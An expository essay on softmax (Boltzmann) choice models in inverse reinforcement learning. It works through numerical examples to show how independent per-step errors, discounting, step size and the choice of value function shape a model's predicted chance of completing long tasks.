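# Per-step softmax errors in models of long human tasks

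## What does it mean to model a person's actions as softmax choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from a record of what they do. Robotics researchers use it to teach machines a task by example, and others use it to study motives. The inference requires an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. A very common one is that people usually pick the better action but make random errors, independently at each step.

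A laboratory technician follows a 100-step procedure to make a compound. At each step she can take the correct action or do something else, which ruins the batch for good. She completes all 100 steps without a mistake. An observer with the complete record asks how much she wanted the compound.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. At every moment the person is in some *state*, which here means the step she has reached and whether the batch is still sound. Each *action* she takes leads to a new state. The *reward function* describes numerically what she wants. Here it assigns a number R to the finished compound and zero to everything else, and the observer is trying to infer R. The record of states and actions is a *demonstration*.

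Distant rewards usually count for less than near ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a compound worth 1 at the last step is worth 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, at the first. The *value* of an action, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s, is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards. Suppose R = 1 and the technician makes no mistakes after the current step. At the last step, the correct action has value 1 and the wrong one has value 0, so the difference between them, called the *action gap* Δ, is 1. At the first step, the gap is about 0.37.

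*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies what goes wrong when IRL assumes a false model of a person. It lists the behavioural models that IRL relies on most: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. The last two allow for error, and both are forms of softmax.

### A single choice

Under softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

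P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b that the person could take in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. With only two actions, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), so the choice probability depends only on β and the gap in value Δ.

At the technician's last step, where Δ = 1, a β of 1 gives the right action a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A β of 5 gives it 99.3%. At β = 0 she is equally likely to choose either action, and as β grows without limit her chance of error approaches zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also use negative β to describe an "anti-rational" person who favours the worst option.

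The same β can give different error rates at different steps. With β = 5, the technician gets the last step right 99.3% of the time but the first step only 86% of the time, because the reward is further away at the first step and discounting shrinks the gap in value between the right and wrong actions. People in this model make the most errors where an error loses them the least value, as they discount it. This is the main difference between softmax and a model with the same chance of error at every step.

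The observer can also estimate only the product of β and R from the record, because the two always appear multiplied together in this task. A technician with twice the R and half the β would behave identically. To say how much the technician wanted the compound, the observer has to fix a value for β first or settle for a relative answer.

### A hundred choices

To compare one guess about R with another, the observer needs the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the whole record if that guess is right. Softmax IRL computes it by multiplying:

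P(record | R) = P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(a₁₀₀ | s₁₀₀)

Strictly, the product should also include the probability of each transition from one state of the world to the next. These probabilities do not depend on R, so they cancel when the observer compares two values of R.

For the technician, the factor at step t is 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔₜ)), with Δₜ = γ^(100−t) × R. If she did not care about the compound, R would be zero, every factor would be one half, and the likelihood would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A flawless run therefore all but rules out indifference, but it sets no upper limit on R. Every factor grows with R, so a larger R always makes the record more likely, even though the likelihood for any fixed R falls as the procedure gets longer. Bayesian methods limit R by multiplying the likelihood by a prior, the observer's belief about likely rewards before seeing anything, to give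 a posterior belief.

Multiplying the factors requires a strong assumption about the technician. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assumed that the person is trying to maximise total reward, and that her policy (her rule for picking actions in each state) is stationary, meaning it does not change over time or in response to what she did and saw earlier. From the second assumption they concluded that the probability of the record is a product over steps.

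Stationarity alone is not enough for that. A technician who always reads the measuring cylinder from the wrong angle follows a fixed policy, but she will make errors at every step that uses the cylinder, so an observer who saw one error should expect the next. The product requires the stronger assumption that the reward function and β together completely determine her action probabilities, so that her past mistakes provide no further information about them. Given the state, the noise at one step must be independent of the noise at the next.

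Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give an example of how odd the softmax model's predictions can be. A person walks to work each day by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, and the observer knows the person's reward function, but the person takes route A four days in a row. On day five the model still predicts route B as confidently as it did on day one, because it treats each earlier choice as a separate error. Laidlaw and Dragan also prove that the same thing happens if the softmax applies to whole sequences of actions instead of single ones, because such a distribution reduces to a single noisy policy under which the next action depends only on the current state.

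Under the independence assumption, earlier steps can affect later ones only through the state. If the technician spills half the solvent at step 12, the spill is part of the state at step 13 and can change what she does there. In principle, a modeller could also include her tiredness or her habit of misreading labels in the state, which would make the assumption much more plausible. But typical states describe the task and not the person. In a dungeon game that Ramachandran and Amir use as a test, for instance, the state covers the player's location and facts such as whether they hold the key or whether the door is locked.

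### Where the rule came from

The formula is older than IRL. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. If that holds, each option has a fixed positive weight, and a person chooses it with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Softmax is Luce's rule with exp(βQ) as the weight. Economists call this rule the multinomial logit model.

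Luce's condition is hard to check in full. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* explains that his original characterization requires data on choices from every possible menu of options, which most experiments and surveys cannot collect. The condition also gives awkward results when options are near-duplicates. Suppose the technician can botch her last step in ten equally worthless ways instead of one. With β = 5, her chance of getting it right drops from 99.3% to 93.7%, although she is no more careless than before. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) cite him and concede that the rule conflicts with accepted assumptions about choice. They adopt it anyway, noting that researchers have used it to explain how people bet and which parts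 of an advert they look at.

The early IRL algorithms that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000 searched for rewards under which the observed behaviour was optimal. Ramachandran and Amir replaced optimality with the softmax over Q*. Their parameter for the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well corresponds to β. Their method returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, because a record of behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify the correct one. For example, the technician may want the compound or her wages, or she may enjoy careful work.

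On randomly generated tasks with between 10 and 1,000 states, the method based on softmax choices recovered the true rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither of the two simulated agents was built to follow the softmax rule. One had learned its task by trial and error and stopped before its policy was optimal, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The softmax model was therefore useful even on data that broke its assumptions, at least for artificial agents and compared with a method that assumed optimality.

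The second line of work began a year later with *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues set out to learn the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS data. Drivers are inconsistent and GPS traces are messy, so no single reward function would make every trip optimal. The researchers therefore used a *trajectory-level softmax*, which makes the probability of a whole route proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so two routes with equal reward are equally likely.

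The literature uses "Boltzmann rationality" for both the single-action and the trajectory versions of the model, which causes some confusion. Skalse and Abate define Boltzmann rationality as a softmax over the Q* values of single actions. Laidlaw and Dragan define it as a softmax over trajectories. Jeon and colleagues work with trajectories and put the single-action version in a footnote.

### Why researchers use it

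The simplest reason to use softmax is that it allows for mistakes. If the technician had fumbled step 100, a method that assumes perfect optimality would have to give zero probability to every reward function under which the fumble was an error, which would imply that she did not mind losing the compound. Under the same method, a flawless run is no evidence against total indifference, because every action is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. Softmax handles both cases. One fumble lowers the likelihood of a large R, but not to zero, and the 99 correct choices easily outweigh the fumble.

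The rule is also convenient to work with. Ramachandran and Amir say their distribution fits their assumptions and "is easy to reason with". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per step, and a second demonstration adds more terms. The slow part is recomputing the values of all the actions for each new guess about the reward, so their algorithm keeps the current optimal policy and updates it as the guess changes, which usually takes only a few steps. In the trajectory-level version, when actions have deterministic outcomes, the likelihood has no local maxima that aren't also global.

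Softmax can also be derived from the principle of maximum entropy. Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. They model this as an average reward that falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many probability distributions over the options would produce that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out one, on the grounds that any other would build in information the observer does not have. This is the distribution that maximises −Σ p log p with the average reward held fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p = β × reward + a constant, which is softmax, with β as the multiplier that enforces the constraint. A smaller shortfall means a larger β. For the technician's last step, a β of 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.27 and a β of 5 to one of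 0.007.

Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent seems too strong, because Simon's satisficer takes an option above a threshold, while the derivation only fixes an average. The derivation shows what an observer should believe about a choice if they know only the average shortfall, which is far from evidence that people choose this way. The gap widens over a hundred steps. If the observer knows only the average shortfall at each step, maximum entropy also makes the steps independent, because the joint entropy of several variables is greatest when they are independent. But an observer who knows that technicians tend to repeat their own mistakes has more information, which the product of softmax terms leaves out.

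A different justification concerns the person instead of the observer. Cundy and Filan take it from work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in which a person begins indifferent between her actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good. Her best policy under that limit is a softmax, and β reflects how much effort she can make. On this account, the noise in her choices comes from the limit on her effort, but that still gives no reason why her errors at step 12 and step 40 should be unrelated.

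### What the later steps are worth

The softmax formula does not specify how to compute Q, in particular what the person expects of her own later choices. That expectation affects how often the model predicts that she will finish. With *optimal values*, Q*, which Ramachandran and Amir use, she expects every later choice to be perfect. With *self-consistent values*, which Cundy and Filan use, she expects her later choices to be as noisy as the present one. *Soft values*, which follow from the trajectory-level softmax of Ziebart and colleagues, combine the later options in each state as (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), so having more options is enough to raise a state's value.

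## Why does the predicted chance of finishing a task fall with its length?

In the softmax model, a person has some chance of error at every step. If a single error ruins the task, her chance of finishing is the product of her chances of avoiding an error at each step. Each of these is less than one, so the product falls as the task gets longer. How fast her chance of finishing falls depends heavily on whether she can undo a mistake and on how much time the modeller counts as one step.

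### A corridor with no way back

Suppose a person walks down a corridor of n steps. At each step she has k actions to choose from. One moves her forward, and the other k − 1 end the task with nothing. A prize worth R, which she does not discount for delay, is at the far end. This is an extreme case of a *narrow task*, one in which few actions at each step keep success possible and mistakes can't be undone. The corridor and the values of k, n and β that follow are illustrations, and nobody has measured these values in real people.

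*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar example from imitation learning, where a machine learns by copying an expert. In a task named CLIFF, one mistake can leave the learner stuck for the rest of the task.

Under optimal values Q*, the right action is worth R at any step, because perfect choices from there on win the prize. A wrong action is worth zero. So the action gap is R at the first step, at the last step and everywhere in between, and softmax gives her the same chance of choosing correctly each time:

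p = exp(βR) / (exp(βR) + k − 1) = 1 / (1 + (k − 1) exp(−βR))

Since her errors are independent, her completion probability, the chance that she reaches the end, is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(finish) = pⁿ

Take k = 4 and βR = 5. Then exp(−5) is 0.0067, three times that is 0.020, and p is 1/1.020, or about 0.98. She finishes a corridor of 10 steps 82% of the time and one of 100 steps 14% of the time. At 1,000 steps her chance is about 2 in a billion. Larger values of βR give very different results:

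| βR | Chance of error per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 82% | 14% | 0.0000002% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 97% | 76% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 0.037% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

The three people in the table would be fairly hard to tell apart on a 10-step task, yet the model's predictions for them at 1,000 steps range from near-certain failure to probable success. A modeller who estimates βR from short tasks therefore needs to do so very precisely to make useful predictions about long ones. If the estimate is 7, give or take 1, the predicted chance of finishing 1,000 steps ranges from 0.06% to 37%.

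The *hazard rate*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, is constant in the corridor. Someone who has completed 900 steps is as likely to fail at the next one as someone who has just started. Doubling the length therefore squares the completion probability, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out for AI systems. At βR = 5, the completion probability falls from 14% at 100 steps to 1.8% at 200.

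This curve assumes fresh, equal noise at every step, as in the corridor, but people's real errors may be neither equal nor independent. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same exponential form for AI systems that solve mathematical puzzles, but only as a null model, and cautions that real reasoning has more structure than a chain that breaks at random.

The person is also oddly overconfident at the start of the 1,000-step corridor. She acts as though getting the first step right guarantees her the prize, when she has almost no chance of getting it. If she used self-consistent or soft values instead, both the action gap at the first step and the completion probability would be different.

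### How much more does she need to care?

Softmax rules out long tasks only for a fixed βR. A fairly small increase in βR is enough to make a much longer task feasible.

To find the βR that gives even odds of finishing, set pⁿ = ½. That means (1 + (k − 1) exp(−βR))ⁿ = 2, so

(k − 1) exp(−βR) = 2^(1/n) − 1 ≈ ln 2 / n

where the approximation is good once n is large. Solving for βR gives

βR ≈ ln((k − 1) n / ln 2)

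With k = 4, an even chance of finishing a 100-step task requires a βR of about 6.1. The required value rises to about 8.4 for 1,000 steps and 15.3 for a million. Every tenfold increase in length adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the required βR.

The requirement grows so slowly because the error rate falls exponentially as βR rises. If the corridor doubles in length, she needs to halve her error rate to expect the same number of errors over the whole walk. Adding ln 2 (about 0.7) to βR does that, however long the corridor already is. In this model, a prize worth 38% more to her makes up for a corridor ten times as long.

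The same relationship gives the task length that a person has a 50% chance of finishing. This length is about 35 steps at βR = 5, and it is inversely proportional to the error rate per step. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this inverse relationship to explain how AI systems that make slightly fewer errors per step can complete much longer tasks. For a person modeled with softmax, the error rate falls exponentially as βR rises, so this length grows exponentially.

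The number of wrong actions at each step affects the prediction in the same way as the number of steps, because the formula depends only on their product, (k − 1)n. A 10-step corridor with 30 ways to go wrong at each step is roughly as hard as a 100-step corridor with three. At βR = 5, she finishes the first 16% of the time and the second 14%. But if two of the four actions at each step were safe, she would finish 100 steps 51% of the time, so the model's low predictions are partly due to how few actions are safe at each step, not only to the task's length.

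Comparing error rates on short and long tasks would test whether the logarithm is enough to save the softmax model. A person with an even chance of finishing a 1,000-step task errs about once every 1,400 steps, and the model predicts the same error rate on a short task with the same prize and number of wrong actions. If people err more often than that on short tasks and still finish long ones, raising βR won't fix the model.

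### What discounting does

The corridor left out discounting, but the usual softmax model includes a fixed discount factor γ, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes. At step t of the corridor, the prize is n − t steps away, so the action gap shrinks to γ^(n−t) R and the chance of choosing correctly becomes

pₜ = 1 / (1 + (k − 1) exp(−β γ^(n−t) R))

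With γ = 0.99, k = 4 and βR = 5, a person has a 98% chance of getting the last of 100 steps right but a 68% chance at the first. Most failures therefore come early, and fewer than 3 people in 100 would get the first ten steps right. Discounting lowers the chance of completing all 100 steps from 14% to about 1 in 8 million.

The laboratory technician with a 100-step procedure is better off because she has only one way to go wrong at each step. With β = 5 and R = 1, she would finish about half the time without discounting, but only about once in 300 attempts with γ = 0.99.

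Discounting also makes the βR needed for even odds of finishing grow roughly exponentially with length, rather than logarithmically. The prize has to be large enough to keep her careful at the first step, where she values it least. A 100-step task now needs a βR of about 12 instead of 6.1. A 1,000-step task needs about 100,000 instead of 8.4, because discounting shrinks the prize's value at the first step by a factor of more than 20,000.

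This matters more because modellers often choose γ without measuring people's patience. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) note in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* that many goals are best described as an undiscounted sum of rewards, with a discount factor added only to make the optimisation easier. When γ is chosen for that reason, it still affects where a softmax model predicts a person will be careless.

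van Seijen and colleagues studied a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end, and found that lower discount factors make the action gap vary more in size from one state to another. They also multiplied all the rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger, and their learning algorithm did about as well as before. A softmax person would behave very differently after such a change. She responds to the absolute size of the gap, and multiplying R by 100 at a fixed β would remove nearly all of her errors wherever the discounted prize was not already negligible.

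### Mistakes that she can undo

In most tasks, mistakes do less harm than in the corridor. Suppose the person stands on a long straight line, n steps from her goal. She can step towards the goal or away from it, and each step reduces her reward by c. The task ends when she arrives. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a softmax person of this kind, who loses 1 unit of reward for every action until she reaches a goal, as a baseline in a study of how people work out what others are trying to do.

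From a distance of d steps, going forward and then making no mistakes costs dc in total. Going backward costs (d + 2)c, since she wastes one step and needs another to return. The action gap is therefore 2c everywhere on the line, and she steps forward with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2βc)). Her average progress per step is the chance of going forward minus the chance of going backward, which simplifies to tanh(βc). If the line has no end behind her, the expected number of steps to the goal is

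n / tanh(βc)

With βc = 1, she steps forward 88% of the time and needs 1.3n steps on average, or about 131 steps to cover a distance of 100. She eventually reaches the goal with probability one, however far away it is. In the corridor, with the same 12% error rate, she would finish 100 steps about 3 times in a million.

Swamy and colleagues capture this difference with a *recoverability constant*, roughly the number of time steps an expert would need to recover from an arbitrary mistake. The constant is two on the line, but in CLIFF it is as long as the task because the learner never recovers. They prove that if a learner can practise in the task and ask the expert for advice, the gap between its performance and the expert's is at most proportional to the product of this constant, the length of the task and the learner's error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020)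 similarly attributes the fast growth of a copying learner's losses to its inability to recover from a mistake.

These results concern machines that copy an expert, and they take the size of the learner's error as given. In a softmax model, the error rate depends on how much value a mistake loses, so fatal mistakes are rarer than harmless ones. That partly protects the person in the corridor, but her error rate is still 2% at βR = 5.

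If the only penalty is c per step and a wrong action traps the person forever, the model gives that action a probability of zero. The person incurs c at every later step, so the gap in value between the right action and the fatal one is infinite. To predict any fatal errors, a modeller has to make the loss from failure finite, as in the corridor, where failure means losing the prize.

Many tasks contain both kinds of mistake. In one of the puzzles that Alanqary and colleagues use, a character walks through a maze to collect a gem, and each key opens only one door. A wrong step wastes a little time, but using a key on the wrong door can put the gem permanently out of reach. The total number of moves is a poor guide to a person's chance of finishing such a task, which depends more on how many of those moves could go irreversibly wrong.

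With a deadline, delays can cause failure, but whether the softmax model predicts that longer tasks are harder to finish depends on how tight the deadline is. With βc = 1, suppose the person has time for 1.2 times the minimum number of steps, which is less than the 1.3 times she needs on average. Her chance of arriving in time falls from 58% at a distance of 10 steps to 14% at 100. If she has time for 1.5 times the minimum, her chance rises from 78% at 10 steps to 97% at 100, because good and bad luck average out over a longer walk.

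### How long is one step?

The calculations so far took the size of each step as given. A modeller could just as well halve each step on the line without changing the person or her task, so that she covers half the distance at half the cost and then chooses again.

She now has 2n half-steps to cover, and β times the cost of each is 0.5 instead of 1. She is expected to take 2n / tanh(0.5), or 4.3n, half-steps, which last as long as 2.2n of the original steps. Merely recording her behaviour more finely has raised the predicted time from 1.3n to 2.2n. The predicted time is 4.1n with steps a quarter of the original length, and 10n with steps a tenth of that length.

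A shorter action makes less difference to how long the task takes. If she walks the wrong way for a second, she loses two seconds, but if she does so for a tenth of a second, she loses only a fifth of a second, so the model gives her a higher chance of making that mistake. As the steps get shorter, each choice approaches 50/50 and her progress slows towards zero.

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves a general version of this for machines that learn the values of actions. When rewards and discounting scale properly with the time step, the effect of any one action on the total shrinks in proportion to the step. In the limit, every action in a state has the same value, so the values no longer show which action is best. In the paper's experiments, standard learning methods collapsed at small time steps, although quicker reactions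 should in principle only help.

Their proof assumes that value changes smoothly as the person moves. This assumption fails in the corridor, where one wrong action, however brief, loses the whole prize. Splitting each corridor step in two, with one safe action out of four in each half, leaves the gap at R but doubles the number of chances to fail. At βR = 5, the chance of finishing the 100-step corridor falls from 14% to 1.8%. Finer steps therefore make the person do worse in both tasks, on the line by making each choice noisier and in the corridor by adding more choices that are just as noisy as before.

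One repair is to divide the difference in value by the length of the step, which gives a rate of gain or loss per unit of time. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this rescaled difference no longer vanishes as steps shrink. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022) defines such a rate, which doesn't depend on the length of the time step, and connects it to Boltzmann choice. In the softmax formula, the repair amounts to doubling β whenever the steps halve.

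Rescaling β this way works well on the line. The expected time stays at 1.3n for any step length, but the variation around it shrinks as the steps get shorter, so the prediction still depends partly on the unit. In the corridor, the rescaling overcorrects badly. Doubling β raises βR from 5 to 10, which raises the chance of getting through 200 half-steps to 97%, when it was meant to stay at 14%. To keep it at 14%, βR should rise only by about ln 2, to 5.7. A single rule for rescaling β will therefore get one of the two tasks wrong, and the maze with its single-use keys has elements of both.

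### What counts as one human action?

Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants ran into this problem decades ago. Their field, human reliability analysis, assigns probabilities to events such as an operator failing to start a safety system. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Boring, 2014) describes a European benchmark exercise in which several teams estimated the probabilities of the same human failures. In the second phase, the teams shared a definition of each failure but divided the work into different numbers of tasks, which accounted for much of the disagreement between their estimates. Most of the disagreement disappeared when the organisers made every team use the same breakdown.

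The teams that divided the work more finely estimated lower probabilities of failure, the opposite of what happens in the corridor. Boring explains that the direction depends on how the errors combine. If any single error causes the failure, splitting a task raises the estimate. If the failure requires several errors together, splitting lowers the estimate, which can become unrealistically low when analysts ignore that one error makes another more likely. Under his guideline, analysts break a task down only until they can identify concrete opportunities for error.

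Even when analysts agree on how to divide a task into steps, they still have to combine the steps' error probabilities into one for the whole task. In *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) simulated operators responding to a power failure at a nuclear plant. Two phases had about 25 procedure steps each, with average error probabilities of roughly 0.0028 and 0.0041 per step. Multiplying the chances of success at each step would put the chance of failure at 6.7% for the first phase and 9.7% for the second. Boring and colleagues instead try using the maximum, median or mean step error probability for the whole phase, which keeps it below 0.5%. They note that the field has no clear guidance on this and that operators can often recover from an error at the step where they make it. Multiplication is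 surely too pessimistic for such a procedure, but an average that ignores the number of steps seems hard to justify as a way to estimate the chance of completing all of them.

In inverse reinforcement learning, what counts as an action often depends by default on what the equipment records. A driver's actions might be the signals sent to the steering wheel and brake, and a website user's might be clicks and scrolls. Video has no such default, and Steinhardt and Evans argue that any method of extracting actions from it makes substantive assumptions about how a person's values relate to her behaviour. They imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether that counts as an action that reveals what he wants is a contentious question about his mental processes, which the video doesn't record.

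The laboratory procedure raises the same difficulty without any video. If each of its 100 written steps takes ten hand movements, the procedure can also be counted as 1,000 movements. With four possible actions at each choice, one of them safe, and βR = 5, the technician's predicted chance of success is 14% if each written step is a choice and 2 in a billion if each movement is. If she instead chooses one of four plans for every ten written steps and carries it out without error, she makes only ten choices and her predicted chance is 82%.

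Roboticists often use the last of these ideas. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the common argument that a robot should commit to several actions at a time, because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. Cundy and Filan make a related change to the model of the person by letting her choose an *option*, a multi-step routine such as driving to a landmark, with a single decision.

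Luce's rule gives the probability that a person picks each available option, but it doesn't specify how often she chooses. Any estimate of β therefore depends on what the modeller counts as a single action. A value fitted to a driver's steering, modelled as ten choices a second, is of very little use for predicting how the same driver chooses a route.

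## Does the fall depend on how the model values future steps?

The corridor predictions so far used optimal values, which assume that the person's later choices will be perfect. Self-consistent values and soft values make different assumptions about those choices. All three give the same prediction for the last step, because no later choices remain, but their predictions differ more at steps further from the end. The table shows her chance of finishing when each step has four actions, βR = 5, and any wrong action ends the task with no reward.

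| Steps | Optimal values | Self-consistent values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 68% | 83% |
| 15 | 74% | 23% | 77% |
| 20 | 67% | 0.08% | 71% |
| 100 | 14% | effectively zero | 33% |

Her chance of finishing falls in every column as the task gets longer, but at very different rates. Only the soft-value column depends on what she could do after a mistake.

### Expecting to make mistakes

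Under self-consistent values, the person knows how error-prone she is. At the last step, the right action is worth R and she takes it 98% of the time, so reaching that step is worth only 0.98R. The right action one step earlier is therefore also worth 0.98R. This makes the action gap slightly smaller, so she makes slightly more errors there, which lowers the value of the step before that.

Let Vⱼ be the value of being on course with j steps left, with V₀ = R. A wrong action is worth zero, so

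pⱼ = 1 / (1 + (k − 1) exp(−βVⱼ₋₁)) and Vⱼ = pⱼ Vⱼ₋₁

The prize is the only reward, so Vⱼ is just R times her chance of finishing from that point. Writing Pⱼ for that chance gives a recursion in a single quantity:

Pⱼ = Pⱼ₋₁ / (1 + (k − 1) exp(−βR Pⱼ₋₁))

With P₀ = 1, the next three values are 0.980, 0.959 and 0.936, close to what optimal values give. But each drop makes the next one larger. Her chance of error at the first step is 7% in a 10-step corridor and 35% in a 15-step corridor. In a 20-step corridor it is 75%, the same as if she picked among the four actions at random.

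This makes her chance of finishing fall faster than exponentially, since each extra step cuts it by a larger fraction than the one before. The acceleration stops at around 20 steps, because she can't do worse than choosing at random. After that the fall is exponential, with each extra step dividing her chance by about four.

Her low expectations are accurate, since she finishes 20 steps less than once in a thousand attempts. The person with optimal values is overconfident, and in this model her overconfidence raises the completion rate to 67%.

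The two models also predict failures in different places. With optimal values, the hazard rate is the same throughout the corridor. With self-consistent values, nearly all failures in a 20-step corridor come in the first few steps, and anyone who reaches the halfway point has a 68% chance of finishing. Records of where people fail could therefore distinguish the two models even if a modeller had chosen β so that both predicted the same overall success rate.

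Under self-consistent values, she can still finish longer tasks if βR is larger. At βR = 5, her chance of finishing falls to 50% between 12 and 13 steps, compared with 35 steps under optimal values. At βR = 7, it falls to 50% at about 60 steps, compared with about 250, and drops below 1% within another ten steps. To have a 50% chance at 100 steps, she needs a βR of about 7.6 instead of 6.1, and at 1,000 steps about 10.2 instead of 8.4. The required βR still grows roughly with the logarithm of the task's length, so self-consistent values don't rule out long tasks any more than optimal values do. But they make the prediction much more sensitive to a small error in βR.

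Expecting mistakes makes her less careful in the corridor but more careful on the long straight line, where she can undo them. Every step on the line costs c. If she expects to step backwards sometimes, she expects each unit of distance to cost more than c, so a step backwards loses more. When her average progress per step is m, the gap in value between forward and backward is 2c/m instead of 2c, and m satisfies m = tanh(βc/m). With βc = 1, m is 0.83 instead of 0.76, so she needs about 1.2n steps to cover a distance of n, compared with 1.3n under optimal values.

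The economists Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2012), in *Recursive Stochastic Choice*, characterise two ways a forward-looking person might take account of randomness in her own future choices. They call one "error-averse", because adding undesirable options to a menu makes it less attractive. Self-consistent values share this property. Reaching the last step is worth 0.993R if that step has one wrong action, and 0.980R if it has three.

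### Counting options as gains

Fudenberg and Strzalecki's other rule, which has a "preference for flexibility", uses soft values. The soft value of the last step, multiplied by β, is log(e⁵ + 3), or 5.02, slightly more than the 5 she gets for winning the prize with certainty. The self-consistent figure is 4.90.

The difference of 0.12 between the soft and self-consistent figures is the entropy of her choice, −Σ p log p. A soft value is the expected reward plus a bonus of entropy divided by β, as if she enjoyed being unpredictable. The three ways to fail slightly increase this bonus, even though they are worth nothing.

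This is less strange under an interpretation common in economics. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) describes travellers who act rationally but respond to factors that the modeller can't observe. At each junction, every road gets a random extra attraction that only the driver sees, and she takes the road with the highest total. If the extras are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look like softmax to the modeller, and the expected value of the best road is the log-sum-exp formula. Each additional road adds another random draw, so the value of the best road is higher on average.

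On this account, no softmax choice is a mistake. That is plausible for a driver who turns off early because she can see a queue ahead. It is much less plausible for the laboratory technician, since it would mean that she ruined the batch because she briefly preferred ruining it to finishing it. If the noise consists of errors, it seems wrong to give her credit for having more opportunities to make them.

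### From single steps to whole routes

In a deterministic environment without discounting, the trajectory-level softmax is the same model as a per-step softmax on soft values. It therefore doesn't avoid multiplying errors over many steps, even though it represents the person as making one noisy choice among complete sequences of actions instead of a hundred separate choices.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose action a in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′. Its soft value is r + V(s′). The denominator of the softmax is the sum of exp(βQ) over all the actions in s, and by the definition of soft values that sum is exp(βV(s)). So

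P(a | s) = exp(β [r + V(s′) − V(s)])

Now multiply these probabilities along a route. The value of every intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign when the person arrives there and once with a minus sign when she leaves, so it cancels. If the final state has value zero, only the rewards and the starting value remain:

P(route) = exp(β × total reward) / exp(βV(s₀))

Expanding exp(βV(s₀)) one step at a time gives the sum of exp(β × total reward) over every possible route, which is the denominator of a trajectory-level softmax. With a discount factor γ below 1, the values of intermediate states no longer cancel, and each state leaves a term of size (1 − γ)V.

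Transport researchers reached this result by modelling how drivers choose roads. In *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) model a driver who chooses one road at a time. They show that her behaviour is equivalent to a single multinomial logit choice among complete routes, of which there are infinitely many because routes can contain loops. They used the model, now called *recursive logit*, to estimate drivers' preferences on a network of more than 7,000 roads without listing any routes. Zimmermann and Frejinger point out that it is equivalent to the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, although the two groups developed their models independently and calculate the values differently.

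Zimmermann and Frejinger illustrate the equivalence with four routes of length 2, 3, 4 and 6, where each unit of length reduces the reward by one and β is 1. A softmax over complete routes gives the route of length 3 a probability of 24%. In the step-by-step version, the driver turns towards an intermediate junction 33% of the time and goes straight from there to the destination 73% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities also gives 24%.

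The equivalence is also why the trajectory model fails to predict the habits of Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter. The trajectory model treats every possible sequence of slips as a separate option, so it differs from a softmax over a short list of plans.

Applying the formula to the corridor only requires counting routes. One route wins the prize and has weight exp(βR). The person can fail at any of n steps in any of k − 1 ways, and each of these routes has a reward of zero and a weight of 1. So

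P(finish) = exp(βR) / (exp(βR) + n(k − 1))

At βR = 5 in a 100-step corridor, the winning route has a weight of 148 and the failures have a total weight of 300, so her chance of success is 33%. At 1,000 steps her chance is 4.7%, compared with about 2 in a billion under optimal values. For long corridors, doubling the length roughly halves her chance instead of squaring it. Applying the noise to whole trajectories slows the fall considerably, but her chance still approaches zero as the corridor gets longer.

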